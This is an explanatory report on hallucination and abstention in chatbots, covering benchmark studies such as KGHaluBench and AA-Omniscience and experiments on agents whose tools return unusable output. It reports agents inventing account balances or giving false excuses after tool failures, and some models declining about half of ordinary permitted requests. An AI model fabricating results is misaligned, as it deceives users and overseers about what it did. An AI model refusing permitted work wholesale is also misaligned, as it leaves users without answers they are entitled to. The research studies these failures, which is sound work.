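OpenAI reports far lower hallucination rates for GPT-6 Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of the launch announcement from a single afternoon. Early copies gave Astra a rate of 4.2%, and a later one gave 2%. The same revision lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI told Fortune it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the performance available to users.

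The formula explains only part of the difference between 2% and 51%. No model in Artificial Analysis' ranking from around September got more than 67% of the questions right, so Astra failed to give a correct answer to at least 33 of every 100. At a rate of 51%, it gave a wrong answer to at least 17 of every 100. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the questions, since Artificial Analysis picks ones that only an expert would be expected to answer.

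Both sources report that Astra fabricates less than its predecessor, but they differ widely on how much it still fabricates. A figure that halves within hours is a poor basis for deciding whether to check an answer. A user who asks obscure questions should expect a rate closer to the higher figure.

### Abstaining without being asked

In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) give a better idea of what models do without special instructions, because their prompt never mentions abstaining. They ask for an overview of about 200 words on a subject picked at random from Wikidata, a public database, and specify three details to include. For the actor Robin Williams, these were his occupation, place of birth and children.

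The researchers tested 25 models, each on ten sets of 150 questions. A small language model picked out the replies in which the tested model declined to answer. A program then compared the rest with a description of the subject and filtered out those about something else entirely. The table shows the results per 100 questions for six models, calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Declined | Failed the comparison | Passed the comparison |
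|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 56 | 22 | 22 |
| GPT-5-mini | 50 | 4 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49 | 7 | 44 |
| GPT-5 | 10 | 7 | 83 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 22 | 78 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 11 | 89 |

Some 2025 models abstained very often without being told to, while others almost never did. Two models from the same company could differ as much as any other two, so a user can't tell from who made a chatbot whether it needs a rule about abstaining.

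GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini are both small OpenAI models, released four months apart. GPT-5-mini, the newer one, gave 18 fewer replies that failed the comparison but also 32 fewer that passed it, so nearly two acceptable replies were lost for each bad one avoided. The two models may also differ in knowledge, so this ratio is only a rough estimate of the effect of caution. GPT-oss-20B declined more than half of the questions, and half of its remaining replies still failed.

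Robertson and colleagues consider abstention rates of around 50% a problem because they severely limit a model's usefulness. But they didn't make the models answer the declined questions, so the study doesn't show how many of these abstentions were mistakes. When Kalai and colleagues made GPT-5-mini guess on SimpleQA, fewer than one in ten of its extra answers were right.

Declining is harder to justify for an overview, which has many parts, than for a SimpleQA question with one answer, such as a birthday. A model that has learned an actor's occupation but not his children's names could give the occupation and flag the names as unknown. If it declines the whole request, the user gets neither. Robertson and colleagues suggest that a model should at least tell the user where to find the information.

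### Longer answers

The same study shows how often replies about the right subject contain wrong details. Among the larger commercial models, about 41% of these replies had all three details right, 40% had one wrong, and 19% had two or three wrong. Among small models, 53% had two or three wrong.

Some of these errors are omissions rather than fabrications, because the researchers counted missing details as wrong. A model that honestly left out the children's names lost the same point as one that invented them. The automatic check also disagreed with human judges about 12% of the time. The 40% is best read as an upper limit on the share of long answers that contain exactly one invented detail among the three requested.

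Larger models improved much more at recognising the subject than at getting the details right. The share of attempted replies that failed the first comparison fell from 55% in small models to 12% in the larger commercial ones, while the error rate for details fell far less. This resembles Claude's mistake about Andrej Karpathy. A chatbot that reliably admits when it doesn't know a name may still invent a place of birth for someone whose name it recognises.

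*AA-Omniscience* and *KGHaluBench* ask each question in a new chat, so their results can't show whether a model is still as willing to say "I don't know" after 40 turns. In the *SEQUOR* experiments, models followed users' style rules less and less as a conversation went on. A habit learned in training may last longer than a rule given in the first message, but that needs a separate test.

### Whether users and companies want more abstention

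Many people in the industry doubt that a more cautious chatbot would sell. Kate Soule, a product director for IBM's Granite models, said on a podcast that a model which says "I don't know" to everything "is not very useful either", according to the company publication IBM Think. Her colleague Chris Hay argued that public benchmarks push companies to maximise accuracy even when this increases hallucinations. OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 also supports this doubt, since it includes prompts for developers who want fewer clarifying questions.

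Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments with film questions also suggest that people like to have an answer, but the experiments don't show that people would reject an AI that sometimes declined to give one.

Evidence on the other side comes mainly from professional work. Artificial Analysis runs a 120-task legal test with Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms. Three AI judges check each piece of work against the source documents, and work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit even if it meets every other requirement. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI advertised that GPT-6.2 Astra passed this test at more than twice the rate of Claude Fable 5.2. A company would advertise this only if it thought its customers cared about invented citations.

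However, a model that declined a legal task would get no credit for it either. The test shows that law firms want work without fabrications, but not that they would accept "I don't know" instead. A lawyer might prefer a memo with a clearly marked gap to one with a false citation, and still cancel a subscription if the model declined to write half of the memos.

Benchmarks reward guessing less than they did in 2025, when nine of the ten that Kalai and colleagues surveyed gave no credit for abstaining. Artificial Analysis (2025) also criticized tests for this when it launched *AA-Omniscience*, and it now includes the *AA-Omniscience* results in its overall ranking of models. Accuracy counts for 10% of the ranking and the hallucination rate for 5%.

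This scoring favours caution, even though accuracy is worth twice as many points as the hallucination rate. The model with 60 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 abstentions earns 6 points out of 10 for accuracy and 2.5 out of 5 for its hallucination rate of 50%, or 8.5 in total. If it had guessed on the 20 questions it declined, its hallucination rate would be 100%. Even if it got half of those guesses right, its total would fall to 7, all of it for accuracy. A developer seeking a higher ranking would therefore have a reason to keep the abstentions.

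The two sides disagree partly because they have different customers in mind. A wrong answer to a trivia question does little harm, while an invented court case can lose a lawyer a client, so how often a chatbot should abstain depends on who is using it. A company could measure demand for abstention directly by randomly assigning users to versions of one chatbot that abstain more or less, then comparing how many keep using each version.

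### Agents whose tools fail

An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a company's customer database, to carry out a task. Users often ask it about facts it cannot have learned in training, such as today's balance in an account, so it should be easy for the model to detect that it lacks the answer. Sethi and colleagues tested what happens when the tool runs but returns nothing usable.

One test used 1,024 requests for exact values from 16 fictional systems, including a bank, a warehouse and a hospital laboratory. The model had to call a tool, which always failed in the same way, even when the model tried again. In two of the eight types of failure, the tool reported an error. In the other six, it reported success but the value was missing, unreadable, out of date or otherwise unusable.

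Suppose a user asks for an account balance and the tool returns "#Zx!!". An honest reply would be that the service returned an unreadable value. The researchers counted a made-up balance, such as $4,182.30, as a fabrication, along with the reply "The current balance is #Zx!!". They counted false excuses separately, such as claiming to have no access to account balances when the tool exists to provide them. The "dishonest" rate combines the two categories.

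The main experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. With a prompt that did not mention how to treat the tool's output, 10.2% of the replies were dishonest. With an instruction to base the answer on the value the tool returned, 14.1% were. The type of failure mattered far more than the prompt:

| What the tool returned | Dishonest, no instruction about output | Dishonest, told to use the returned value |
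|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" instead of the value | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| Unreadable text | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| Outdated information or no current value | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| Data without the requested field | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| An empty result | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| A server error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| A timeout | 1.2% | 0.0% |

When the tool reported a failure, the model almost always passed this on. It went wrong when it had to recognize that an apparently successful result was useless, most often when the result contained something else in place of the expected value.

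Instructing the model to use the returned value seemed to increase fabrication, although people write such rules to prevent it. The difference for the main model is small compared with the uncertainty in both figures, but the same instruction also raised fabrication in three other models, by 6 to 17 percentage points. Like a ban on inference, it specifies what the model should rely on but not what to do when that is missing.

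Sethi and colleagues found the same gap in commercial practice. They read the standard prompts of nine software frameworks for building agents, and none specified what a model should do after a tool failed. They tested three of these prompts. The dishonest rate was 12.1% with smolagents, 13.4% with LlamaIndex and 24.7% with CrewAI, whose prompt has the firmest requirement for a final answer. The CrewAI and LlamaIndex figures come from a simpler, single-turn procedure, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others.

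Telling the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before answering nearly eliminated dishonest replies under the researchers' own prompt, and it also helped in all three frameworks. The rate of dishonest replies fell from 28.3% to 6.1% with CrewAI in the eight systems set aside for a final check, from 13.4% to 3.6% with LlamaIndex, and from 12.1% to 5.8% with smolagents. At least 99.7% of the replies marked "FAILED" were honest. Nearly half of the replies that left out the label were fabrications. An ordinary program can check for the label and keep replies without it from reaching the user.

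Every tool call in the experiment failed, so a model that wrote "FAILED" every time would have had a perfect score. The study therefore doesn't measure over-abstention, in this case how often the added line would make a model reject a valid value.

Some replies counted as "dishonest" are also much more serious than others. A customer who reads that their balance is "[REDACTED]" or "#Zx!!" will notice that something is wrong, but $4,182.30 looks real. The published rates count both kinds of reply, and they are highest for failures where the model had a placeholder to repeat. The share of replies that would deceive somebody is probably lower than the published rates.

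It was also difficult to judge whether a model's excuses were honest. In 336 of the requests, the user asked for something the tool wasn't designed to provide, so a model that said it couldn't supply it was telling the truth. The AI judge often labeled such replies dishonest, and a human reviewer rejected all ten such verdicts in a sample. The researchers therefore excluded these requests from the main results, which cover the other 688. The judge was another Gemini model, and one person checked only 30 of its labels.

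### What changes when the model can search

A chatbot with a search tool can look up Adam Kalai's birthday instead of recalling it, but it has to recognize that it needs to search, find the right page, and report what the page contains. *AA-Omniscience* excludes search, so its error rates are probably higher than those of a chatbot with search on the same questions.

Such a model still benefits from detecting when it lacks an answer, because that is when it should search. Jackson and colleagues argue that an overconfident model may fail to use its tools, while a badly calibrated one may also use them unnecessarily. For work with tools, they recommend models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which answered only 16% of their questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%. Gaps in knowledge can still cause trouble, since a model that misinterprets an acronym in the question may search for the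 wrong thing.

Search also gives users sources they can check, so they don't have to rely on the model's confidence. If the chatbot cites a page for a date, anyone can open the page and see whether the date is there. A developer can have a program or a second model check every claim this way, roughly as the judges do in the legal test. Soule expects that models will always hallucinate to some extent and that developers will need such checks.

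Search results may be irrelevant or lack the evidence needed to answer a question. Sethi and colleagues review earlier studies of how models respond to such results. RGB tested whether models would decline to answer when every document was irrelevant, and *FaithEval* found that models gave unsupported answers when the documents contained no evidence. In both cases, the honest reply is that the search found no answer. If a model gives a date anyway, for example, it has fabricated the date, even if it adds a link, and a reader could discover this by opening the link.

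Checking whether a cited page supports an answer would not reveal an error in the page itself. *ClashEval* found that altered documents could make models abandon answers they had correctly remembered. Suppose a model knows someone's birthday but finds a page that gives the wrong date, perhaps because it describes someone else with the same name. If the model repeats that date and cites the page, it hasn't invented anything and the citation will pass the check, but the answer is worse than the one it would have given from memory.
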